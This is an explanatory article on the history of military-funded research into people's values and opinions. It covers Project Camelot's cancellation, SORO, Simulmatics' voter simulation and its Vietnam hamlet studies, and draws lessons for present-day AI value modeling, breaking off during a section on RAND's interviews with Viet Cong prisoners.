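# Defense-funded research on people's values: past controversies and their lessons for AI value modeling

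## What is defense-funded research on values?

Defense-funded research on values is social and behavioral science in which a military department or one of its agencies pays scholars to study what people believe, prefer and consider right. In the United States, the money comes from the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. Much of it is distributed through agencies such as the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's agency for long-range research. The people studied may be the country's own troops, its citizens, or residents of foreign countries where its forces operate or might have to operate in the future.

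Defense-funded research on values is about a century old. Psychologists tested American recruits in the First World War, and during the Cold War sociologists and anthropologists used military funding to study why revolutions break out. Today military sponsors also pay for AI models of norms, opinions and decision-making. Some of the older programs ended in scandal. The best known is Project Camelot, an Army study of revolution that the Secretary of Defense cancelled in 1965 after an outcry in Chile. Professional associations responded by writing ethics rules for researchers who questioned people in the field, but a team can now model a population's values without doing fieldwork.

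### Values, norms and models

Value modeling means building a computer model of what a person or group prefers, approves of or considers right, to predict their judgments or use them to guide an AI system. The data usually come from a survey or from many choices people have made between two answers.

A value in this sense is a priority, such as security or independence, that a person carries from one situation to the next, whereas a social norm is a group's shared expectation about how one ought to behave in a given situation. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a common habit but not a social norm, because most people would do it whatever their neighbours did. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should.

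People's own preferences can differ from what they believe the norm to be. In a 1972 study that the encyclopedia cites, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A model of the landlords' own preferences would therefore show more tolerance than a model of the norm they perceived. This gap is useful to anyone who wants to change behavior, because telling landlords what other landlords think might be enough to do it.

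One purpose of such a model is to predict how a population will answer questions. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained separate language models for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. Each model learned from between 92,000 and 193,000 examples in which a person of known age, gender, education and political leaning had preferred one answer to another. Before choosing an answer, the model generates a rationale in terms of personality, culture, values, moral intuitions and beliefs about the world. The researchers compared the spread of the models' answers with real survey results from each country, and their models scored on average 8.59 percent better than the best rival method. They acknowledge that using one model per country obscures differences of region, language and class.

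The other purpose is to make an AI system act as certain people would want. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, state outright that they are not trying to predict what users will choose. They drew on a 57-item questionnaire that 959 Americans had filled in, which yields a score *u* for each of 19 values, relative to the person's own average. When the person asks for advice, a classifier rates how far each value bears on the question, with a relevance *r* of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two,

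*s* = *u* × *r*,

and shapes its reply around the two values with the highest product. Someone who prizes security and asks about leaving a steady job will get different advice from someone who prizes novelty, and a purely factual question will get the ordinary answer.

In practice, the two purposes share data and often share the model. Dey and colleagues also tested their country models as reward models, which score an AI system's answers so that developers can train it toward answers people like. With no extra training for either task, the models beat the best alternative by 5.19 percent at scoring answers and by 6.34 percent at simulating populations. Survey questions can also be reused for training. For *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), researchers wrote 594 short descriptions of ten basic values and used them both to measure the values a language model expresses and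 to train it to express others.

### One survey, four uses

Suppose a research team surveys 2,000 residents of a district about the local police. The interviewers ask whether people trust the officers, whether they would report a burglary, and what their neighbours would say if they did. They also record each person's age, occupation and street.

Different people could use the same answers for different purposes. An officer new to the district could learn how to talk to residents, for example that older people expect a greeting before a question, or that nobody speaks frankly in the market. The mayor could serve residents by addressing their main complaint, such as a lack of patrols after dark. A propaganda unit could find undecided residents and write messages to win them over, with or without identifying itself as the source. A security service could find the streets and trades where hostility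 is highest and start its arrests there.

Knowledge or a tool is called dual-use when it serves both a benign purpose and a military or harmful one. Both armies and civilian agencies can use it for good or harm. An army may want a survey of people's values so that its patrols give less offence, and a civilian ministry may want the same survey to help it arrest people.

A model can extend the survey to people who were never interviewed. Once it has been trained on 2,000 answers to predict distrust from age, occupation and street, its owner can estimate the distrust of every other resident. Each estimate describes people similar to the resident and will often be wrong about the individual. Such errors matter little when the estimates are used to target leaflets, but they are serious when used to decide whom to arrest.

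The survey is invented, but Pentagon advisers of the early 1960s did want social knowledge for this mixture of purposes. Seymour Deitchman ran research at ARPA, DARPA's forerunner, on counterinsurgency, the effort to defeat an armed movement by separating it from the population that supports it. His book *The Best-Laid Schemes* (1976) quotes at length from the papers of the time. Defense officials pointed out that American personnel had to work with foreign soldiers and civilians. A committee on limited war asked how allied governments could better relate to their own people. Advisers hosted by the Smithsonian Institution proposed research toward "a technology of persuasion". In 1963 their successors recommended studies of "the optimum uses of repression, diversion, and concession" in countries at risk of internal war. That phrase refers to a government's choice of policy rather than a list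 of suspects, though a government that chooses repression will soon need such a list.

In an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, the historian Joy Rohde concludes that social knowledge gives some people power over others and so "can injure as well as protect".

### How the military became a patron

American psychology first became a publicly useful science through its work in the First World War. Psychologists designed tests to sort recruits, programs to keep up morale, and propaganda for enemy audiences. After the war, universities opened new departments, and according to Rohde's Stimson Center essay, membership of the American Psychological Association nearly quadrupled in fifteen years.

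The Second World War brought more disciplines into defense research. Political scientists, anthropologists, sociologists and historians at the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, wrote more than two thousand reports on foreign politics and peoples. In 1943 the government set up an Applied Psychology Panel under Walter Hunter of Brown University. At its peak the panel spent a million dollars a year, according to Brown Alumni Magazine's *Preparing for the Push-Button War* (2007). That was only part of what the government spent on psychology.

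After the war, the obvious civilian successor was the National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950, but it gave social science very little. Rohde writes that federal law all but prohibited it from funding most social research until 1954. The wording of the 1950 act was looser. It did not mention the social sciences but left room for "other sciences", according to the University of Toronto's notice of the historian Mark Solovey's book *Social Science for What?* Much of the barrier was caution. The physicist Harvey Brooks, who sat on the foundation's governing board from 1962 to 1974, recalled in a 1983 essay for the Social Science Research Council that many leading physical scientists feared the natural sciences would suffer too if Congress turned against the social research. The board therefore kept to social research that looked like natural science, with strict methods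 and some bearing on national welfare and defense.

The foundation's spending on social science stayed small even after it opened a Division of Social Sciences in 1958. The division's budget was $750,000, more than half of it for anthropology. Social Science Space's *Timeline of US Government and Social/Behavioral Science* (2016) quotes a board member who called the social sciences "a source of trouble beyond anything released by Pandora". Congress did not add the social sciences to the foundation's charter by name until 1968.

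The Navy had no such qualms, and ONR, which dates from 1945, spent over 17 million dollars on psychology in its first decade. That is about 1.7 million a year, more than twice the NSF's total social science budget in 1958. The money reached more than 120 universities and led to over 800 journal articles and sixty books. These totals come from John Darley, a psychologist whose own laboratory at the University of Minnesota received ONR money, so he was not a disinterested source, but the scale is not in doubt. By the early 1950s the Department of Defense supplied about 40 percent of all federal support for the social sciences, according to the National Research Council's *The Funding of Social Knowledge Production and Application* (1978).

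Counterinsurgency then gave the Pentagon a reason to look beyond psychology. In 1961, at President Kennedy's request, Congress voted about 120 million dollars to expand research on limited war. According to Deitchman, the physicist who chaired the committee on how to spend it told the Secretary of Defense that a third world war, perhaps already under way, might turn out to be "the social scientists' war". According to Rohde's essay, defense spending on social sciences other than psychology was 15 million dollars a year in the early 1960s, and the budget rose to 40 million by 1967. Tallies for these years vary with what the compilers counted as social science, but all of them show an increase. *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) reports that in 1965 the Pentagon had over 20 million dollars for social research, while the State Department's research bureau had only 125,000.

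Rohde concludes that scholars turned to the military because other federal money was scarce, not because they had a natural affinity with soldiers. Scholars of the time described their position similarly. In 1966 a writer in The Harvard Crimson backed a separate foundation for the social sciences, arguing that researchers who needed government money could get it only from agencies with political or military interests. Scarce federal money does not fully explain why scholars turned to the military, since private foundations also funded research. The Ford Foundation was arguably the largest funder of basic behavioral research until it closed its program in 1956.

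The military's share shrank once new civilian agencies began to fund social research in the 1960s. In fiscal 2020, the Department of Defense accounted for $7.0 million of the $1,002.7 million that federal agencies committed to basic psychology research at universities, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for basic research performed at universities and colleges in psychology*. These figures exclude applied research and all research outside universities.

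### The Special Operations Research Office

Some of the Cold War money went to existing university departments, and some paid for new institutions, such as the Special Operations Research Office (SORO). The Army founded SORO in 1956 at American University in Washington, which ran it with Army funding. For its first three days it was called the Psychological and Guerrilla Warfare Research Office. Its staff first wrote handbooks for Americans serving abroad, then studied psychological warfare, the social psychology of counterinsurgency and the politics of building new states. They could read classified military and intelligence reports that most university researchers never saw.

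According to INFORMS's *Operations Research Office/RAC*, the Army placed an earlier research office at Johns Hopkins University to create an atmosphere of intellectual independence that would draw academics into government work. SORO followed that pattern at American University. The university had twice lost its accreditation, and with SORO it rose into the top ten universities for federal social research.

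SORO was one of 66 federal contract research centers in 1962, most of which depended on Pentagon funds, according to sociologist Christian Dayé's review of Rohde's book on the subject. SORO's researchers disagreed about what they owed the public. Earl DeLong held that scholars should supply knowledge and leave its use to policymakers. Jeanne Mintz thought that researchers had to consider what others might do with their results, and that they served freedom best by serving the government. Robert Boguslaw wanted social science to inform citizens instead of the state. Dayé faults Rohde for presenting this history as the military's encroachment on an older scholarly world. He argues that places such as SORO were built around their sponsor's needs from the start.

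In 1964 SORO took on Project Camelot, by far its largest undertaking. SORO changed its name after the Camelot scandal, and the university ended its affiliation with the office in 1969 after student protests. Nearly all the staff moved to a private research institute, out of sight of their academic colleagues.

### Contracts, consent and review

Defense funding usually starts with a solicitation, a public call for proposals that describes the research an agency wants. In one round of Minerva, a Pentagon program for university social science, about 180 applicants responded to nine published topics, and officials chose among the applicants after peer review, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Awards $20.8M in Grants for Projects to Support Research*.

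Winners receive either a grant or a contract. With a grant, the agency supports work the researchers proposed, and they normally owe it reports and keep the right to publish. With a contract, the agency buys specified work for its own use and can set tasks, deadlines and limits on release. Either can pay for basic research, which has no product in mind, or for applied research toward a stated need. Michigan State University (2025) announced an $860,000 grant from the Office of Naval Research (ONR) to its psychologists for tests that identify people who can carry out complex procedures when short of sleep. The legal form alone is a poor guide to how tightly a sponsor controlled the research. In earlier decades, the Navy funded psychology almost entirely through contracts, as an ONR program listing shows, and those contracts still produced hundreds of open journal articles.

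Two further safeguards protect the people being studied. Informed consent means that a person agrees to take part in research knowing its purpose, sponsor and risks, and is free to refuse. A resident who answers the police survey believing that a university is paying for it, when an army is, has not given informed consent. In human-subjects review, a board checks a study's risks and consent process before approving it. US universities call this board an institutional review board, and such boards became standard only in the 1970s. A board reviewing the police survey would ask who will see the street names, and whether people can safely refuse an interview in a place where they fear the police.

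Both safeguards depend on having participants whom someone can ask, and research on value models often has none. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) used prompts from existing datasets to examine the value preferences of published language models, and states in its ethics note that it collected no human-subject data. A team that models the district's attitudes from the old survey file could truthfully say the same.

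## Why was Project Camelot cancelled?

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled Project Camelot on 8 July 1965, before it had collected any data. SORO, the Army's research office at American University, had spent about a year planning the study and describing it to scholars it hoped to recruit. Those descriptions were a major cause of the outcry in Chile, because in them SORO itself explained what the Army wanted to know and why.

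### What SORO planned

The Army's internal task statement gave the project's official title as "Methods for Predicting and Influencing Social Change and Internal War Potential". Internal war was the planners' term for revolution, guerrilla war and other organised violence within a country. On 4 December 1964 SORO sent scholars a summary of the project, which the sociologist Horowitz reprints in *Project Camelot and Chile* (1967). The summary lists three aims: to find ways to assess a society's potential for internal war, to identify actions a government might take to relieve the conditions behind it, and to judge whether anyone could build an information system to supply the facts for both tasks. SORO expected to spend about 1.5 million dollars a year for three to four years, mostly on Latin America, with a field office in the region.

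The true sums were probably smaller. Deitchman, who oversaw counterinsurgency research at the Pentagon, recalls that the Army set aside about half a million dollars for the first year and spent only half of it. It planned to spend about a million a year after that.

A day after writing to the scholars, SORO issued a second paper for Army officers. *Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research* (Hunt, 2007) quotes both documents, which differ most on Camelot's second aim. The scholars read about actions by which a government might relieve discontent, while the officers read about comparing the effectiveness of "military and quasi-military postures, practices, and levels of military involvement". Neither account is false, but a scholar who saw only the first could easily have taken Camelot for a study of economic development. SORO also told the scholars that "counterinsurgency"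 was a misleading label and that some pronounceable word for "insurgency prophylaxis" would be better.

The officers' paper also explains what SORO meant by a social system. A country consists of groups that provide for their members' needs. When a group stops providing for them, it tends to break down and its symbols lose their value. Its members then look for other ways to improve their lives, which may include wildcat strikes, sabotage and shootings. To model this process, researchers would have to measure how much people still believed in their institutions, as well as how poor they were or how many rifles they had.

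SORO relied on the political scientist Harry Eckstein for its theory of revolution. Eckstein separated the precipitants of a revolt from its preconditions. A precipitant, such as sudden economic hardship, sets off the violence. Preconditions are the deeper causes, such as long-standing divisions between social groups. If two countries suffered the same hardship and only one revolted, the model was meant to explain the difference by their preconditions.

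Rohde reconstructed the planned steps from SORO's files. In the first year, the researchers would search existing studies for "social variables", features of a society that seemed related to conflict, and connect them in a model. They would then write twenty-one case studies of internal wars since 1940, from Argentina in 1943 to Turkey in 1960, to learn which variables had mattered and how much. They would spend the last two years on five countries that seemed open to revolution. By February 1965 the likely choices were Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela, though SORO considered replacing two of them with African and Asian cases. Finally, the team would test the revised model's predictions in a single country.

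SORO called the project a feasibility study because nobody knew whether such a model could work. A member of the State Department's science staff left a briefing impressed by the Army's realism. One briefer had said that predicting half of the causes would put them "half way down the road".

### How Chile found out

Chile was not among the countries SORO meant to study. The trouble began on 5 April 1965, when Rex Hopper, the sociologist who directed Camelot, wrote to Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist then teaching in Santiago. Hopper offered him 2,000 dollars to spend a month at a planning conference in August and enclosed a description of the project that named the Army as its sponsor.

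On 22 April, Galtung refused to take part in Camelot. Horowitz (1965) gives his reasons in *Vida y muerte del Proyecto Camelot*. Galtung could not accept the US Army as sponsor of a study of counterinsurgency, or the idea that an army, whose business is conflict, was an agent of development. He thought the design was lopsided because it covered how to deal with rebellion in Latin America, but nobody proposed to study the conditions under which Latin American countries might intervene in the United States. He also worried that American sociologists would crowd out Europeans working in the region, and that Camelot's pay would wreck the local market for social scientists.

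In the same weeks, Hugo Nutini, a Chilean-born anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was in Santiago on other business. He had asked for a post on Camelot, but SORO had instead agreed to pay him a small fee, 750 dollars by Horowitz's account, to find out informally whether Chilean scholars would cooperate. Nutini behaved like an official representative and spoke to some 150 academics and officials. According to Rohde, he told scholars that the National Science Foundation was paying and that the eminent sociologists Seymour Lipset and Robert Merton were taking part. Neither claim was true, and nobody knows why he made them. The lie was easy to expose because Camelot was unclassified and SORO made no secret of the Army's role.

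By then, Galtung had shown the project papers to colleagues. At a meeting with the vice-chancellor of the University of Chile, Nutini talked for half an hour before the sociologist Eduardo Fuenzalida asked who was sponsoring the project and what its military implications were. Before Nutini could answer, Fuenzalida took out SORO's letter of 4 December and read it aloud in Spanish.

On 12 June the Communist newspaper El Siglo ran the story under the headline "Yankees Study Invasion of Chile", and Radio Havana and Radio Moscow repeated it. Chilean newspapers on both the right and the left called Camelot a Pentagon plot. In the Chamber of Deputies, the Communist Jorge Montes quoted SORO's letter and called the project espionage disguised as science and an attack on Chile's sovereignty. He also cited Eduardo Hamuy, who ran a social research centre at the University of Chile and called the project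 "systematized espionage". Montes was wrong to say that Camelot's researchers were already at work in Chile and in several African and Asian countries, but SORO had stated that it wanted to "predict and influence" political change. Deitchman remembers seeing those words in the papers sent to Galtung and realising that research in Latin America was in trouble and possibly over.

The charge of intervention was easy to believe because in April the United States had begun landing troops in the Dominican Republic to stop a movement that wanted to restore the elected president. There were 24,000 troops, according to Rohde's Stimson Center essay. News reports covered Camelot and the landings together. Camelot's premise was that the US Army could help bring about peaceful change in Latin America, and Chileans could compare this with the Army's actions in Santo Domingo.

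The anger was strongest among educated people. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *A Year After Camelot* reports that a Chilean sociologist ran a poll in August 1965, at the height of the dispute, and found that only 16 percent of respondents had heard of the project. These were the best educated respondents, and all of them condemned it. Scholars with no link to Camelot suffered as well. The Chamber of Deputies denounced Dale Johnson, an American studying Chilean industrialists, as a Yankee spy.

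### From Santiago to Washington

Ralph Dungan, the US ambassador in Santiago, had never heard of Camelot, and in mid-June he cabled Washington to demand an explanation. The State and Defense departments blamed each other for two weeks, and then someone, almost certainly at the State Department, told the press about the quarrel. The Washington Star reported it on its front page on 27 June, and Senator Eugene McCarthy called for an inquiry.

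McNamara announced the cancellation on the morning of 8 July, hours before a House subcommittee opened its hearing. SORO's director, Theodore Vallance, was due to testify and did not yet know that the project had been cancelled. Secretary of State Dean Rusk then asked McCarthy for a private meeting, which averted a Senate investigation.

The State Department knew more about Camelot than its officials suggested. Deitchman counts at least a dozen Army briefings at the department from August 1964 onward, and one State official had a seat on Camelot's planning group. Another wrote to Vallance as late as 25 May 1965 to thank him for keeping the department so closely informed.

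The State Department intervened once before the scandal, over Canada. SORO had considered including the French-Canadian separatist movement in Quebec. In May, State Department officials wrote to the Army that such a study seemed unwise and might harm relations with Canada, where people were "always very sensitive to any implication" of American interference. They asked the Army to drop the study even if science suffered, and on 8 June the Army agreed. No similar objection to the Latin American cases appears in the record, although five of those countries were to be studied far more closely than Quebec.

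Rohde describes the officials' reasoning as a calculation of political risk, and adds that some of them privately doubted the whole project but had no power to stop it. That may be so, but the officials had no formal power over the Quebec study either, and a letter was enough to stop it. They seem to have understood why Canadians would resent a foreign army studying their separatists, but to have given less weight to the same resentment in Peru or Bolivia until Chileans expressed it in public.

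### Rival explanations

Many American social scientists thought Camelot was a good study and the Army was at worst the wrong sponsor. The political scientist Gabriel Almond called it "a straightforward basic study of social systems" and opposed the cancellation. The sociologist William Goode would gladly have spent ten years carrying it out. Jessie Bernard, a sociologist who worked on the project, wrote that its driving idea was that people could achieve peacefully the goals they sought through violence. Horowitz found similar hopes among others at SORO. They believed the Army needed educating, and some felt freer there than at a university. None thought of themselves as spies, though one admitted that the team didn't much want to ask too many questions about where the money came from or what the project was ultimately for.

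On this view, the remedy was to move such research to a civilian agency. Representative Donald Fraser told Vallance that in helping poorer countries develop, "it ought not to be the military that is providing the main thrust". Horowitz partly agreed. He suspected that Latin Americans were so used to the State Department's meddling that they would have accepted Camelot as routine if that department had paid for it.

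Horowitz also had serious objections to the project's design, which a change of sponsor would not have fixed. SORO never settled whether it was studying revolution or ways to prevent it. Its planners treated stable societies as healthy and revolt as a breakdown, and never asked whether a particular revolution might be desirable. They also left out the influence of the United States on the countries they planned to study. One planning paper recommended Paraguay as a case of transition from "dictatorship" to "political stability", though Paraguay under Alfredo Stroessner was both a dictatorship and very stable. By treating the two as opposites, the planners avoided asking whether stability was desirable there.

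Deitchman wanted the research to succeed, but he judged it more harshly as science. SORO's plan of early 1965 called for gathering enough information to serve any model the team might later invent. He thought this was circular, because researchers cannot know which facts to collect until they know what the model will contain. With only twenty-one past cases and an open-ended list of variables, many different models would also have fitted history equally well. In the spring Deitchman urged SORO to begin with one country instead of twenty-one. He also pointed out that a study on this scale would itself change the societies it was meant to observe. He and a colleague privately agreed to have Camelot cancelled if the August conference did not produce a firm research plan, so the project might well have ended that autumn even without the controversy in Chile.

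Galtung and many Chilean scholars objected on political grounds, because a foreign army proposed to learn how their country might be steered and had not asked anyone there for permission. Nutini's lie made the offence worse, because it left the people he approached unable to give informed consent. Several American defenders blamed the whole affair on Nutini, but honesty would not have met Galtung's objection, since he had refused the invitation after reading an honest description. He later wrote that he saw nothing wrong in general with research sponsored by the Defense Department.

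There was reason to worry about how Camelot's findings might be used. SORO's letter referred scholars to the proceedings of its 1962 symposium, where Eckstein ranked the kinds of knowledge an army needed for internal wars. He ranked the causes of revolutionary ferment first, because an army could use that knowledge to repress it "or for that matter to induce it at the source". Eckstein's theory became Camelot's main theoretical basis. A Chilean who looked up the proceedings would have learned that a model built to prevent revolutions might also be used to start them.

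Rohde instead attributes the cancellation to a turf fight between the State Department and the Pentagon. State Department officials had watched the Pentagon move into foreign policy for years, with a research budget they could not match, and the protest in Chile gave them a chance to push back. In an internal memo of 15 June, Allan Evans, the department's deputy director of intelligence and research, wrote that the uproar allowed "direct action against danger we suspected but were unable to prove". The House subcommittee also blamed the State Department for the steady leaks. This is the most convincing of the four explanations for why McNamara acted when he did, because it rests on what officials wrote to one another at the time. But it depends on the Chilean protest, since Evans could do little until Chileans objected, and their objections were not about how the two departments divided their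 work.

### What it changed among scholars

Historians disagree about how the affair affected American social science. Mark Solovey argues that it set off an "epistemological revolution", in which scholars came to doubt that social research could be free of values or separate from politics. Rohde finds little sign of this in the first year or two. When an audience member at a joint meeting of anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists in Washington in December 1965 suggested that military sponsorship might raise ethical problems, the panel "demolished" the suggestion, according to SORO's staff newsletter. No American professional association publicly condemned Camelot, though several later wrote ethics codes.

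The absence of criticism is weaker evidence than it seems. Horowitz observed at the time that many leading figures held government contracts, and that few colleagues were in a position to challenge them. The revolution Solovey describes may also have come later. Rohde herself writes in her Stimson Center essay that scholars could present the military as a force for progress until the late 1960s, when the Vietnam War made that claim untenable. Camelot gave critics an example, but the war probably changed more minds.

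### New rules and old research

In August 1965 President Johnson directed the Secretary of State to ensure the propriety of government-sponsored social research on foreign affairs. The State Department set up a Foreign Affairs Research Council to review studies that involved foreign travel, contact with foreigners or other sensitive work. Grants to universities were exempt. The council's staff assessed whether a study might embarrass the United States, not whether it was good science or fair to the people in it. In its first two years the council reviewed 284 projects, refused six and attached conditions to many others, often a higher level of secrecy.

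Even this procedure angered social scientists, who had said little in public about Camelot until then. The anthropologist George Murdock called it "a dagger aimed at the integrity and independence of the behavioral scientist". Goode feared that foreigners would assume every approved scholar worked for the government. As scholars argued with the State Department, the Pentagon came to look more supportive of them.

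The congressional subcommittee that heard Vallance, chaired by Dante Fascell, was gentle with the behavioral scientists and wanted more of their research, better coordinated. The sociologist Robert Nisbet, whom Hunt quotes, read the hearings with amusement and concluded that the government loved the behavioral sciences "not despite but, apparently, because of their sins". The subcommittee's proposals included a social science adviser to the president and a National Social Science Foundation, separate from the National Science Foundation, that would give scholars a civilian source of money, but neither was created.

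The research continued. On 9 July, one day after the cancellation, the Army gave SORO a new task statement, "Measurement of Predisposing Factors for Communist Inspired Insurgency". The staff were to divide the work into small studies and stress the limited purpose of each. In August Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, ordered the services to classify documents that implied American involvement in another country's internal affairs. Individual studies could be public, but not their connection to the larger objective. Brown also asked the National Academy of Sciences for advisers, and remarked that "the simple manner of phrasing a particular task" could affect whether people accepted it. Chileans had objected to what they read in an open document, and the Pentagon responded by writing fewer of them, which would have made it much harder for any later scholar in Galtung's position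 to learn what a study was for.

In *Project Camelot and the Career of Cold War Psychology*, the historian Ellen Herman (1998) lists successors to Camelot in Colombia and Peru, and reports that the Pentagon admitted four years later that it had not ended a single social science project because of the scandal. She also reports that in 1965 ARPA hired Abt Associates, whose president had been a Camelot consultant, to design Politica, a computer game that simulated internal war in Latin America. Herman connects the game to the 1973 coup against President Salvador Allende because it had predicted that Chile would remain stable after a military takeover. The consultant's involvement in both projects shows that people and methods carried over from Camelot, but not that officials decided on a coup because of a simulation.

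Lasting limits came only when Congress turned against the Pentagon's wider role abroad. Legislators briefly cut the social research budget after Camelot, but it then rose with the war in Vietnam. In fiscal 1968, Defense had $27 million for foreign area research, compared with the State Department's $5 million. Deitchman names Mike Mansfield among the senators who came to see such research as a symbol of military overreach. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred Defense money for any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Some scholars had defended Camelot as basic science, but Defense could now fund only research with a clear military use.

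## How did methods for predicting opinion move between elections and war?

Robert McNamara cancelled Project Camelot before SORO had built a model of any country. By then the Simulmatics Corporation, a small New York company, had a working computer model of American voters, which it had built for the Democratic Party. By the mid-1960s the company depended partly on Pentagon contracts. Half a century later the British firm SCL Group moved in the opposite direction, from defense work into American elections.

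### The 1960 voter simulation

Ed Greenfield, an advertising executive, founded Simulmatics in the late 1950s, and the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led much of its research. The Democratic National Committee hired the company in 1959 and John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign hired it in 1960, according to the historian Jill Lepore's *Scientists Use Big Data to Sway Elections and Predict Riots* (2020). Pool, the psychologist Robert Abelson and the political scientist Samuel Popkin later described the company's model in their book *Candidates, Issues, and Strategies* (1964).

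The researchers took the answers of more than 100,000 people from the archives of the pollsters George Gallup and Elmo Roper, and sorted these people into 480 voter types by region, size of town, race, income, religion, sex and party. One type was white, Catholic, lower-income Democratic women in eastern cities. The researchers then grouped the poll questions into 52 issue clusters, such as foreign aid or civil rights. This produced a table of 24,960 cells, each showing how many people of one type had been for, against or undecided on one issue. Each type had only about 200 people on average, and each poll had asked about only a few of the issues, which left many cells with far fewer answers.

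To simulate a state, the team worked out what share of its voters belonged to each type and took a weighted average:

*K* = Σ *w*ₜ × *k*ₜ

Here *w*ₜ is the share of the state's voters who are of type *t*, *k*ₜ is the share of that type expected to vote for Kennedy, and *K* is Kennedy's predicted share of the state's vote. The formula assumes that voters of one type are equally likely to vote for Kennedy wherever they live in a region, so the predictions for Maine and New York could differ only because the two states had different mixes of types.

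The numbers *k*ₜ came from rules that the researchers wrote. In August 1960 Kennedy's campaign wanted to know what would happen if his Catholicism became the main issue. The rules moved Protestant Democrats to Richard Nixon in proportion to the anti-Catholic feeling their type had expressed in polls, and moved some Catholics who had voted for Eisenhower back to the Democrats. Another rule had Protestant Republicans vote as they had in 1956. An academic assessment, *Election Simulation* (1965), pointed out that this rule already favored Nixon, because 1956 was a Republican landslide. The team concluded that Kennedy had already lost most of the Protestant votes he would lose, and would do better to confront the religious issue than to avoid it.

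The simulated ranking of 32 states outside the South matched the November results fairly well. Its correlation with Kennedy's actual share of the vote was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The researchers found a lower correlation for earlier polls that had asked people directly about Kennedy and Nixon. But correlation only measures whether the model put the states in roughly the right order and spacing, so a model that overstated Kennedy's vote by ten points in every state would score just as well. The comparison also tested only one scenario, in which religion outweighed every other new issue of the campaign.

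It is unclear whether the simulation helped Kennedy win. The company took credit for persuading him not to play down his religion and to take a stronger line on civil rights, according to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*. Thomas Morgan looked into this for Harper's Magazine in 1961 and found no known influence on how Kennedy handled the religious issue. Morgan allowed, in a passage quoted by Digital Trends, that the simulation may have given "some psychological support" to strategists who already agreed with its findings. This seems the fairest reading, since nobody has shown that Kennedy would have acted differently without the simulation.

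The publicity after the election was mostly hostile. *The People Machine*, by the curator Dag Spicer (2020) for the Computer History Museum, recounts that critics thought a campaign with such a machine had an unfair and perhaps sinister advantage. Eugene Burdick named a novel, *The 480*, after the voter types. In 1964 the writer Irving Kristol dismissed Simulmatics as "a struggling little company" that had trouble covering its costs. The blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces his remark from a review of Lepore's book. Both reactions had some basis, because the idea was powerful but few customers wanted to pay for it between elections.

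### Measuring opinion in Vietnam

The Pentagon offered steadier funding. According to Spicer, Simulmatics earned income from ARPA in most years it operated. Much of the work concerned counterinsurgency in Latin America and Vietnam, and some of it involved searching foreign newspapers and broadcasts for words that might signal a coming revolution. Pool also built a simulation of international crises. In *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holme and Tsvetkova (2025) place that simulation and the voter model among the forerunners of today's experiments with AI agents.

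Researchers also moved from election work to war work. Popkin, junior author of the book on the voter simulation, directed projects at Simulmatics from 1965 to 1967 and then published on authority in Vietnamese villages. The voter model could not be used in South Vietnam because it depended on years of archived polls. The country had no such archive, so the company had to send people out to collect opinions in person.

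Simulmatics' best documented study in Vietnam, commissioned by the Army, examined whether the grades in the Hamlet Evaluation System could be trusted. The US mission had set up the system in January 1967 at McNamara's request. Every month, American advisers graded the military, political, economic and social conditions of each hamlet in their districts from A, fully under government control, to E, with a further category for hamlets that the Viet Cong held. A computer in Saigon compiled the grades. Like the voter simulation, the system reduced a population to a large table, with hamlets as the rows.

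For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), teams of students from Saigon University interviewed 543 villagers and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. They asked about Viet Cong attacks and taxes, schools, wells, and misconduct by friendly troops. Analysts turned the answers into grades on the Army's scale and compared them with the grades the advisers had given. The students skipped hamlets graded E or held by the Viet Cong because interviewing there was too dangerous.

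Agreement with the villagers was close to nil:

| Source of the comparison grade | All factors | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | not calculated | not calculated |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The company's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The figures are correlations with the advisers' grades. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 28 percent for the security grades and 0.5 percent for the villagers' overall view. The advisers were also more optimistic than every other source about development, such as health care, schooling and public works.

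Pool and colleagues nonetheless called the system "basically sound" and recommended that the Army keep it. They argued, correctly, that both sets of grades contained random error, which lowers any correlation between them. If each set has a reliability of 0.5, the two cannot be expected to correlate above 0.5 even when they measure the same thing. But for random error alone to lower the correlation to 0.07, at least one set would have to be nearly all noise. The other possibility is that the advisers and the villagers were judging different things. Either would be a problem for anyone using the grades to learn what villagers thought. The security grades look more trustworthy, though the hamlet chiefs who supported them were officials of the government that the advisers were there to help.

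One recommendation in the report was to turn the system into a "hamlet information bank" that could show advisers which civilian programs needed attention and help them pick priority areas for military operations. The residents who supplied the answers could have known little about these uses, because the teams worked in a way meant to keep them from connecting the student interviewers with the Americans who were questioning the district advisers.

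ARPA came to doubt the work it was getting from Simulmatics. The company had promised to study everything about the Vietnamese, but some people at the agency thought this was a way "to study nothing at all", in Lepore's words, quoted by Digital Trends.

### RAND's interviews and the case for bombing

A larger study shows how officials could use opinion data they liked. In 1964 the RAND Corporation began interviewing Viet Cong prisoners and defectors for the Pentagon, to learn why they fought and what might make them stop. RAND's name had become synonymous with Air Force-sponsored research, according to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Mai Elliott's *RAND in Southeast Asia*. By the end of 1968 RAND staff had completed 2,371 interviews, which filled over 60,000 pages.

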